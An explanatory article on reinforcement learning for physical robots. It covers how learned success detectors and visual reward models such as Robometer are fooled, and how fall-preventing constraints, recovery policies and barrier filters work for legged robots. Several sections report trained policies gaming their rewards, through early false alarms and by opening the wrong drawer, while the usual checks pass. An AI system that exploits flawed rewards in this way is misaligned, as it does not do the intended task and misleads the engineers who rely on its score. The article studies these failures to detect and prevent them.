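The person labelled fewer than one in 200 of the images from practice, which is little work for the improvement. But with the questions alone, the robot solved one task fully, one partly and one not at all.

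Each percentage comes from only ten attempts. A policy that fails one time in five would still succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so "100%" doesn't mean these skills were dependable. The difference between 0% and 100% on all three tasks is much less likely to be luck. Simulated tests, with five training runs of each method on each task, also support this difference. On a door-opening task, for example, the combined method succeeded nearly every time in all five runs. Questions alone and VICE alone each worked in some runs and failed in others, and the plain classifier failed in all but one.

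Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* notes that classifier-based rewards have mostly succeeded on simple, short tasks, where the robot needs little exploration to find the goal. Each new task also requires starting again, because the classifier learns nothing from the previous one. General visual reward models, which score any task from images and an instruction, are meant to remove that need.

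The classifier can also miss unsafe behaviour, even with better labels, because it judges single images. If the arm slams a mug into place hard enough to crack it, and the crack faces away from the camera, the image still shows a mug on a coaster.

### How 95% becomes 28%

Success detectors were still a problem in December 2025. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of robot arm on eight tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a rag. They repeat a warning from work on HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which a person corrects the robot during practice. A detector may reach 95% precision in offline tests, meaning that 95% of the successes it reports are real, but can still report many false successes and miss many real ones when the robot starts practising.

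Part of the explanation is that success is much rarer during practice than in an offline test. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time, whether or not the image shows success. Half of the images in an offline test might show success, but perhaps only 2% do during practice, because the robot spends most of its time reaching, fumbling and failing.

| Out of 1,000 images | Offline test | Robot's practice |
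|---|---|---|
| Show success | 500 | 20 |
| … of which the detector reports | 475 | 19 |
| Don't show success | 500 | 980 |
| … of which the detector reports as success | 25 | 49 |
| Share of reported successes that are real | 95% | 28% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. To keep its precision at 95% during practice, its false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.1%. These figures are for a policy that has not yet learned anything. Once the policy starts to favour positions that trigger false alarms, the share of detected successes that are real will fall further.

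The rewards in the study make early false alarms especially rewarding for the robot. Zhao and colleagues gave it 10 for a success and −0.05 for every other step, and multiplied later rewards by 0.97 for each step of delay. An attempt ended as soon as the detector reported success. Under this scheme, a real success on step 60 is worth about 0.3 at the start of the attempt, and a false alarm on step 10 is worth about 7.2. If the robot finds a reliable way to set off a false alarm early on, training will strongly favour that over doing the job.

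A common response is to collect more images in advance and add hand-written rules to the detector, but this takes a lot of work for each task. Zhao and colleagues instead had the operator correct the detector with a foot pedal during practice. The program retrained the detector after each correction, whether the detector had reported a false success or missed a real one.

This is more work for the person than the method of Singh and colleagues, in which the program chose a few dozen images and the person could ignore the rest. The operator has to watch the robot and notice its errors. But someone standing next to the arm can see behind the gripper, so the trick with the hand and the camera would be much less likely to work.

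It isn't clear how much the retraining helped. The new method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, but it also used a new rule for learning from the operator's takeovers, and Zhao and colleagues list the retrained detector among the choices that all the methods they compared depended on. They removed other parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered, but not the retraining. They also don't count the false successes that remained. The main support for retraining is the arithmetic and their experience that a precise detector is crucial when only success earns a positive reward.

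### Rewards written by language models

Large language models can write the reward. In Eureka, a system from 2023, GPT-4 receives a description of the task and writes several reward programs. The system trains policies on them in simulation, reports the results to GPT-4 and asks for improved versions. This can replace days of trial and error by an engineer, and it would probably catch a mistake like the one with the brick, since a robot that flips bricks never completes a stack.

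The loop is much less likely to catch a missing limit on force. If the feedback to the language model covers only task success, a reward that makes the arm slam a block into place looks as good as one that makes it push gently. It may even look better, because the slamming arm finishes sooner.

A reward can also contain a limit that does nothing. Suppose a language model writes this reward for moving a block 30 cm to a target:

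reward = −(distance to the target in metres) − 0.01 × (size of the motor command)

The last term may not prevent rough movement, though it looks like a safeguard against it. A fast push might use a command of size 1 for 10 steps, and a gentle push a command of size 0.2 for 50 steps. The average distance to the target is about 0.15 m in both cases.

| | Fast push | Gentle push |
|---|---|---|
| Total for distance | −1.5 | −7.5 |
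| Total for motor commands | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Return | −1.6 | −7.6 |

The fast push earns much more reward than the gentle one, and raising the weight of 0.01 on the motor-command penalty doesn't change that. The gentle push uses a fifth of the command for five times as long, so both pushes incur the same penalty at any weight. Squaring the size of the command would help, because the fast push's penalty would then be five times the gentle one's. But the weight would still have to be above 0.75, 75 times its original value, for the gentle push to earn more. Someone who sees a term for motor commands in the program could easily assume that it prevents the problem.

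DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka for moving policies from simulation to physical robots, gives the language model a safety instruction along with the task, and the model writes a reward with extra terms that restrain the robot's movements. This makes it less likely that the reward will omit smoothness altogether, but the terms still have to be the right size. The surest way to check this is to measure forces and sudden jerks in test attempts, separately from the reward and the success rate.

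## A robot that opened the wrong drawer

Unlike a success detector, a general visual reward model doesn't need retraining for each new task. Two such models from 2026, RoboReward and Robometer, have helped physical robots improve. Later that year, researchers found that training with either one can make a robot succeed more often but also act on the wrong object more often.

### How the two reward models work

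Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a general vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to grade a video of a whole attempt. A grade of 1 means the robot made no progress towards the instruction, and 5 means it carried it out fully. Most collections of robot videos contain almost only successes, so they created failures by using language models to write new instructions that the existing videos satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of an arm putting a pepper into a pot is a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. They trained the model on about 45,000 graded examples.

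A physical robot arm that could open a drawer in 10% of attempts reached 80% after training on grades from the larger model, RoboReward-8B, and 90% when a person graded each attempt instead. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that the more accurately a reward model graded a fixed set of attempts, the more often the policy trained on it succeeded (a correlation of 0.83). They concluded that this accuracy test is a good guide to how well a reward model will work in training.

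Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained Robometer on more than a million videos from people and 21 kinds of robot. Robometer estimates progress at each moment of a video and the probability that the robot has finished the task. During training it also learned to pick the better of two videos for a given instruction, which let Liang and colleagues use failed attempts that nobody had graded. In some pairs, one video showed a different task, and Robometer was trained to give it a progress score of zero. In others, part of a successful video ran backwards.

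Liang and colleagues compared the two models on a physical arm. Training raised success on one task from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. They traced the gap to RoboReward giving top scores to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. Robometer seemed to have fixed this problem.

### The middle drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested this in a simulated scene with a cabinet. The robot was told to open the middle drawer, and the upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The rest were "other failures", and in most of them the robot made little progress.

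A program sorted the attempts by reading the drawer positions from the simulator. The reward model never received these positions, so the researchers could measure what the robot did independently of its score.

The robot used a diffusion policy, which generates each short burst of movement by refining random noise in steps. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts, and 14.1% ended in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues then improved it by reinforcement learning, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. They ran this training five times, with 5,040 practice attempts each time.

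As a control, they trained the same starting policy in the same way, but with true completion as the reward. This reward comes from the simulator and depends only on how far open the middle drawer ended up. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
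| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both figures rose in all five Robometer runs. The rise of 1.6 points under true completion is small enough to be due to chance. Since the policy, the scene and the learning method were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

Liang and colleagues recommend the recipe in the third row. The robot loses a point for every step, gets some of it back for progress, and the attempt ends when Robometer's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this threshold stopped 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures. On average, it stopped the wrong-object failures at step 236 of 300 and the successes at step 295. A robot that pulled the wrong drawer therefore avoided about 60 more steps of penalties than one that succeeded. Early false alarms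 are especially rewarding here for the same reason as in the attempts that Zhao and colleagues' detectors cut short.

Luo and colleagues also ran the trained policies, without further training, on a physical Franka arm in front of a real cabinet with the same dimensions. Each condition had 120 trials, split evenly over three training runs for the two trained conditions.

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
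|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap between the two trained policies has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 25 points. But each of the three Robometer runs had at least 9 wrong-object failures in 40 trials, and none of the three control runs had more than 5.

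### Why both usual checks passed

Robometer passed the two checks that usually lead engineers to trust a reward model. It gave successes higher scores than failures, and the robot's success rate rose during training.

The usual measure for the first check is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Robometer reached 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts. It reached 0.539 when the failures were limited to those involving the wrong object, so it could hardly tell the middle drawer from the upper one.

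The overall figure hides this because wrong-object failures were only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%. Against the other 83%, Robometer reached 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76, because in most of the failures tested the robot had achieved almost nothing, which made them easy to recognise.

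To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction and scored the same videos again. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell to almost zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than failed attempts that had pulled out the top one (0.60). Robometer recognised that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Both models had been trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, but a video of a completely different task is much easier to reject than one of the right action on a neighbouring object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object.

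The second check passed because actual success rose from about 17% to 27%, which would have looked like normal progress to anyone watching only that number. The control did better, but teams usually rely on a visual reward model because they have no true measure of completion to compare with.

### Which outcomes training amplifies

Training made wrong-object failures more common even though successes scored slightly higher. This happened because a behaviour can spread without the highest score, as long as it scores better than the attempts it replaces.

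Training that starts from a useful policy usually limits how far the policy can drift from its starting point. A common way to write this is that training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new policy's attempts. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the old policy, so training changes the policy less when β is large.

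At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total. This means that reward − β × log(new ÷ old) must be the same for every attempt, and rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is large, e^(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β, and the share of a whole class of outcomes changes by a factor of about

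1 + (mean reward of the class − mean reward of all attempts) ÷ β

So under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the average of the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, it competes with all the attempts. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Successes and wrong-object failures are both far above 0.32, so both should become more common.

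Here is the calculation with β = 0.5, which is an arbitrary choice:

| Outcome | Attempts out of 512 | Mean reward | e^(reward/0.5) | Attempts × multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 88 (17%) | 0.64 | 3.60 | 317 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 72 (14%) | 0.61 | 3.39 | 244 | 23% |
| Other failure | 352 (69%) | 0.18 | 1.43 | 504 | 47% |

The other failures fall from 69% to 47%, and the two high-scoring outcomes, successes and wrong-object failures, both increase. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual attempts when they trained a second starting policy with Robometer. They compared the same test scenes before and after training, and found that 302 other failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures.

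The table simplifies by treating the reward as constant within each class. Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to each of the 512 attempts with its own score, choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it did in training. This predicted 9.7 points more successes and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The measured increases, averaged over eight training runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training also produces new ones, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

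Variation within a class matters most when training is strong. If rewards were constant within each class, very strong training would leave only successes, because 0.64 is more than 0.61. In practice, it favours whichever class contains the highest scores. Luo and colleagues showed this with a more restricted kind of training, which left the policy unchanged and only learned which of 24 fixed noise patterns to start it from. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A falling success rate would alert the engineers, but the problem is harder to catch with gentle training because the success rate goes up.

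### Predicting the failure with two cubes

An explanation found after the fact can fit one task by coincidence, so Luo and colleagues used the rule to make predictions about a second task before training. In that task, a simulated arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Stacking the decoy counted as a wrong-object failure.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, not its colour. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, it usually still reached for the same place. A decoy stack therefore took the place of a target stack, and the two had to be compared with each other. Robometer was also biased by position, giving higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube was in the second position.

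With a decoy that was almost the same red, this led to opposite predictions for the two arrangements:

| Target cube | Mean reward, target stack | Mean reward, decoy stack | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.55 | 0.67 | More decoy stacks | 20% → 69% |
| Second position | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

Both predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated decoy stacks, so the task itself was not the problem. The rule also correctly predicted no increase in decoy stacks when the target was in the first position and the robot practised with both a near-red and a blue decoy. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero in that case.

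In the second arrangement, the average reward over all attempts was 0.34 and decoy stacks scored 0.52, so the drawer version of the rule would have wrongly predicted more decoy stacks. Choosing the right comparison requires knowing that this policy picks a position first, which Luo and colleagues learned by swapping the cubes.

### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so engineers can apply it before they train anything:

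1. Run the starting policy on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. The check flagged five, and in all five the learned reward led to more wrong-object failures than the true reward did. In the other four, it did not. They made seven of the nine predictions before training.

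The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run takes 5,040. A program can label the attempts in simulation, and a person can label them on a physical robot by watching the videos. Before reinforcement learning, Robometer's scores for the real arm's wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all the arm's trials, so the check would have flagged the problem on the real arm too.

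However, the check only covers failures that somebody has thought to label. A team that sorts attempts by which drawer moved won't discover that the reward also favours yanking the right drawer hard enough to damage it. The starting policy may also never produce a harmful behaviour that appears later in training, in which case the team has no examples of it to score.

### Putting the other drawers back

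If a reward fails the check, training more gently only slows the problem. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures kept growing as the policy moved away from its starting point. They tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, but this made the ranking worse because Robometer doesn't distinguish the drawers.

They fixed this by changing the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, a program copies the state of the scene, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its original position, and renders the images again. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer where it started, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

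The average reward for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. With these numbers, the calculation above gives about 32% successes and 11% wrong-object failures. In the training runs, successes rose to about 31% and wrong-object failures ended at about 16%, much the same as with true completion. On the physical arm, policies trained with the repaired reward made wrong-object failures in 10.8% of 120 trials, down from 24.2% with the original reward. They succeeded about as often (18.3%). In the stacking task, the repair removed all decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

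Two controls help to explain why the fix works. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not solve the problem. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm also worked badly. Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't be used directly on a robot that learns in the real world. It also hides side effects. If the arm knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the program stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the attempt. Designers would need a separate penalty or constraint for damage to other objects.

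It is not clear how common the problem is. Luo and colleagues studied only two tasks, with between one and eight training runs for each reward, and the physical arm never learned from its own attempts. They tried their restricted form of training on both tasks with two reward models, and wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings. The upper drawer also started partly open, which gave the robot an obvious wrong thing to pull. But many real kitchens and workshops have several similar objects within reach, so the situation is plausible.

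### False successes and reworded instructions

Other weaknesses of visual rewards are easier to notice. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used a general vision-language model as a success detector without training it for robots. In a simulated assembly task, the reward rose steadily while the true success rate stayed at zero. The model often detected success too early, for example when the gripper had only picked up the object. Unlike the drawer failure, this one is obvious to anyone who measures the success rate.

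They fixed it by rewriting the instruction. They took a few demonstrations, usually three, and cut each into clips that ended at successive moments. A second model proposed new wordings, and the program kept a wording if it made the detector more accurate on these clips. The program gave false successes 100 times the weight of missed ones. In a task where the robot had to move a can, the share of unfinished clips that the detector accepted fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes it recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success test.

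The zero comes from the same clips that the program used to choose the wording, so new attempts may still fool the detector. All the clips came from successful demonstrations, and those counted as failures only showed the task before it was finished. None showed the robot doing the right thing to the wrong object, so this method gives no particular protection against opening the wrong drawer.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, kept the video fixed and changed only the wording of the instruction. They collected 2,390 test cases from real robot videos and 21,673 rewordings that kept the original meaning. In one example, a reward model gave the same video a 1 when the instruction was to pick a radish and then place it in a pink bowl, and a 5 when it was to place the radish in the bowl after picking it. The most disruptive rewordings turned an action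 into a description of the result, or the reverse. With these, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model, gave both failing and passing grades to 61% of the videos, and RoboReward-8B did so for 11%.

Steadier models were also better at picking the best of 20 attempts at a task, so the test measures something useful. But it can't detect a model that ignores the instruction, because that model would give the same grade however the instruction was worded and get a perfect score for steadiness. RoboReward-8B was among the steadiest models and still failed to distinguish "open the middle drawer" from "open the top drawer". A fuller test would also change the meaning slightly, by naming a different drawer, and check that the grade changes.

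## Walking robots that learn with fewer falls

Even with a reward it can't exploit, a robot has accidents while it is learning. For a legged robot the usual accident is a fall, which can damage the motors and interrupts training. Soft or uneven ground is hard to simulate accurately, so some engineers train walking robots on real ground. They have tried to prevent falls by limiting how far the robot tilts and by adding a second controller that takes over when the robot is close to falling. Others correct each command before the robot carries it out.

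### A limit with an adjustable price

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained the Minitaur, a four-legged robot that weighs about 7 kg. The robot took more than 12 seconds to get up after a fall, longer than a whole attempt at walking.

They used constrained reinforcement learning, which usually means that the robot maximises its expected return while keeping the expected number of falls below a cap. Ha and colleagues limited the tilt of the robot's torso instead, because tilting comes before a fall and the robot can measure it at every step:

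maximise the expected return, subject to: average margin ≥ 0

The margin is how far the torso's tilt is from its limit, which is 15° forwards or backwards and 30° sideways. The smaller of the two distances counts, and the margin is negative when the torso tilts too far. The designers only have to choose the limits, without deciding how much reward a degree of tilt is worth.

The learning rule works that out with a **Lagrange multiplier**, written λ, which acts as a price per degree. The robot learns to maximise

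reward + λ × margin

and after each update the price changes too:

new λ = old λ − step size × average margin

The price rises while the robot exceeds the limit on average, and falls, though never below zero, while the robot stays within it.

Suppose the robot can lunge, which earns 10 and exceeds the limit by 4° on average, or step carefully, which earns 7 and stays 2° within it. With a step size of 0.04, the updates go like this:

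| Update | λ | Score for lunging | Score for careful steps | Robot's choice | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 7.00 | Lunge | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 9.36 | 7.32 | Lunge | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 8.72 | 7.64 | Lunge | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 8.08 | 7.96 | Lunge | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 7.44 | 8.28 | Careful | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 7.76 | 8.12 | Careful | 0.48 |

The next update starts from 0.48 again, so the last three rows repeat. A real policy changes gradually instead of jumping between gaits, but its penalty would also settle near 0.5, where both gaits score 8.

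If the designers double the task reward, the penalty at which the gaits score equally doubles to 1, and the learning rule finds the new value without help. With the fixed penalty for a broken cup, somebody had to notice the change and reset the number.

Ha and colleagues also had to keep the robot inside its training area. They trained separate policies for walking forwards and backwards, and before each attempt a program chose the one that would take the robot towards the centre. A hand-written controller stood the robot up after a fall.

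| Surface | Training area | Time to learn both directions | Times a person had to reset the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 × 2 m | 1.5 hours | 0, 0 and 2 in three runs |
| Foam mattress | 1.85 × 1.3 m | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
| Rubber doormats with crevices | 2.4 × 2.4 m | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 |

An earlier system had needed two hours and hundreds of resets to learn to walk in one direction on flat ground. The mattress and doormats required extra resets mostly because their training areas were smaller. Training on the real ground can be worth the trouble, since a policy trained on the flat floor failed on both surfaces, while the robot that trained on the doormats learned to shake its leg when a foot got caught.

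The number of resets doesn't show how often the robot fell, because it usually got up by itself. Ha and colleagues compared falls only in simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times while learning with the constraint and more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty of the best size led to fewer falls than the constraint, but a penalty 100 times larger stopped the robot from learning to walk well. The advantage of the constraint is that nobody has to search for the right penalty size, which would cause extra falls on a physical robot for every size tried.

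### What a limit on the average allows

In the worked example, the robot ends up lunging in a third of its updates. It still meets the limit because one lunge at −4° and two careful updates at +2° average to zero.

An average can hide a fall in the same way. Suppose the torso tilts forwards by 5° for 99 steps, and then the robot lies on its face at 90° for one step. The average margin below the 15° limit is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 75, or about +9°, so the penalty for tilting would drop towards zero.

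A cap on the falls themselves also allows some falls. If the cap is 0.05 falls per attempt, the robot may fall 50 times in 1,000 attempts. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, object that such a cap permits rare catastrophes, and that a robot may stay within it during training but exceed it later against an opponent it hasn't met.

The learning rule may not keep to the cap. *SafeExplorer* tested two constrained methods on simulated robots with a cap of 0.05 falls per attempt. Both met the cap on an easy robot that can only move in a flat plane. On the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, one of them settled at 0.96 falls per attempt, 19 times the cap. With that method, the robot fell about 37,400 times during training, compared with 17,500 for a standard method with no protection and about 12,900 for the other constrained method, which uses a Lagrange multiplier.

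Part of the reason is that these methods raise the penalty for falling only after the robot has fallen too often, and a high penalty doesn't help much if the robot hasn't yet found any gait that keeps it upright.

### A second policy that catches the robot

A recovery policy steps in before the fall. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, trained the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs 12.7 kg, with two policies. The learner policy practised the task, and the recovery policy brought the robot back to a balanced standstill. The recovery policy took over when any of these things happened:

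- The torso was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm.
- The robot tilted by more than about 15° sideways, forwards or backwards.
- The robot moved sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second.
- The torso rolled sideways faster than about 29° per second.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues based these limits on whether the robot could still stop itself by taking a step within reach. They then adjusted them on the real robot while it moved at random.

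If the learner gets control back as soon as the readings return to normal, it may immediately push the robot past the limit again, so that the two policies keep swapping control. The program therefore uses a simplified model of the robot's body to predict what would happen if the learner took over. It hands control back only if no predicted state in the next 0.16 seconds would trigger the recovery policy.

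Suppose the recovery policy has reduced the tilt to 12°, but the learner's next actions would increase it by 20° per second. After 0.16 seconds the tilt would be 15.2°, so the recovery policy keeps control. At 10° per second the tilt would reach only 13.6°, and the learner could take over.

The learner loses a point for each step on which the recovery policy acts, so it gradually learns not to need the policy. The takeovers also distort the data that the learner trains on.

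On the real robot, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three skills:

| Skill | Practice | Falls | Steps controlled by the recovery policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% at the end | 34% less energy than a standard trot |
| Catwalk, with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% at first | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than normal |
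| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | Up to four jumps on two legs |

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), a separate account for Google, reports four falls in the balancing task.

This is a very good record for a robot learning on its own hardware, but 74 minutes is a short test. A robot that fell at random once every 25 minutes on average would still have about a 5% chance of lasting that long without a fall. The learner also chose only settings such as the stepping frequency, and a conventional controller turned them into forces, which probably prevented many falls. In the balancing task, which the robot had already practised in simulation, the recovery policy was still in control for two-thirds of the steps at the end of training, so the robot had not yet learned to balance by itself.

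The real robot also used a simpler hand-back rule. Predicting the future took too much computing, so the recovery policy simply ran for one second each time. The evidence for looking ahead comes from simulation, where a heavier robot learned the catwalk:

| Setting | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,000 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,000 | 1,575 |
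| 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,000 | 1,433 |
| 0.16 seconds, with a stricter trigger | 275 | 247,000 | 677 |

Looking further ahead prevented most of the robot's falls and reduced its reward only slightly. The stricter trigger, which halved the allowed sideways and rolling speeds, cut the reward by more than half and changed the number of falls by less than the variation between training runs. The recovery policy was in control so often that the robot had little chance to practise the catwalk.

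An earlier, more cautious method called Recovery RL switches to the recovery policy when a neural network predicts danger. The network had learned from a policy that tried to cause accidents. On the real robot, Recovery RL also avoided falls at the start of catwalk training, but the recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the method of Yang, Zhang and colleagues.

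### When the recovery policy fails

A recovery policy that often fails can be worse than none. *SafeExplorer* tests in simulation the way Yang, Zhang and colleagues store and penalise takeovers, though with a different trigger and recovery policy. On the Go1, where the recovery policy succeeded at least 97% of the time, the method cut falls from about 17,500 to 5,400. On the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose recovery policy succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time, falls rose from about 37,600 to 55,200. On a two-legged walker, still weaker recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as training without one.

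When a recovery policy takes over often, even a small failure rate causes many falls. If it takes over ten times a minute and fails 2% of the time, the robot falls 12 times an hour. *SafeExplorer* recommends measuring the recovery policy's success rate before any training on the task.

The recovery policy may also have to learn by falling. *SafeExplorer*'s method reduced falls on the Go1 by a factor of 21, but only by a factor of 2.8 once the falls from training the recovery policy were included. Those training falls happened in simulation, where they did no damage. A team that had to train the recovery policy on a physical robot would avoid far fewer falls.

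### A barrier in front of a wall

A safety filter checks every command, so it can correct a movement well before the robot needs rescuing. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, built one for training the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. It relies on a **control barrier function**, a formula that turns the robot's situation into a number h. The number is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The filter only allows commands that satisfy

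rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

For a robot walking straight towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. If the robot walks at speed v, h shrinks at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α × h. If α is 1 per second, the robot may walk at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away. The filter leaves the policy's command alone if it is within this limit and otherwise replaces it with the nearest allowed speed.

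Suppose the policy always asks for 1 metre per second, and the filter acts every half second:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Fastest allowed (m/s) | Policy's command (m/s) | Actual speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.125 |

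Without the filter, the robot would hit the wall after two seconds, but with it the robot keeps getting closer without ever reaching the wall. When a robot can move in several directions, the filter reduces only the part of the movement that goes towards the obstacle, so the robot can still step sideways. The calculation is short enough to run on thousands of simulated robots at once.

The filter can fail if its time steps are too long. If α were 3, it would allow 3 metres per second at a distance of 1 m, and in a half-second step the robot would travel 1.5 m and hit the wall. Yang, Werner and colleagues prove that as the steps get shorter, the protection approaches that of a continuous filter. They used steps of 0.005 seconds for the humanoid.

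### Training with the filter and walking without it

A safety filter normally stays on the robot permanently. Yang, Werner and colleagues wanted to remove it after training, because the filter needs accurate position estimates and a humanoid's are noisy. Their policy therefore had to learn to give safe commands without it.

A filter alone doesn't teach the robot to slow down near a wall. At 0.5 m from the wall, commands of 1 m/s and 0.5 m/s lead to the same movement and the same reward, so neither has a higher advantage and training doesn't favour the slower one.

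Yang, Werner and colleagues therefore added a penalty for the command itself. In the wall example, a command of 1 metre per second is 0.5 too fast, so the first part of the penalty is 0.5. The second part grows with the gap between the policy's command and the corrected one, and adds 0.63 here. A command of 0.5 metres per second or less gets no penalty. The policy now learns from every correction, whereas crashes, the usual source of a penalty, would be rare.

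They tested the combinations on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often it succeeded in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training method | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it. Without the filter, it did worse than a policy trained with no safety measures.

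With the filter off, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did no better than the one trained with only the penalty, since the 0.8-point difference could easily be chance. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the safe behaviour that remained. The filter sped up training and prevented collisions during it, and the combination did better when random disturbances affected the robot's movement (91.7% against 87.6%). But removing the filter raised the failure rate of the policy trained with both from 1% to 7.3%.

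For the G1 humanoid, Yang, Werner and colleagues used one barrier for the distance to the nearest obstacle and another for the distance between the swinging foot and the next stair. The physical robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed 30 cm stairs without seeing them. With a policy trained without the barrier, the robot caught its feet on the stair edges and stumbled. Yang, Werner and colleagues don't say how many attempts each test included, so these results are demonstrations, not measured success rates.

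The humanoid trained entirely in simulation, unlike the Minitaur and the A1. The filter therefore protected simulated robots, and mainly saved training time. To protect a robot that learns on its own hardware, the filter would have to work with the same noisy sensors that made Yang, Werner and colleagues want to remove it.

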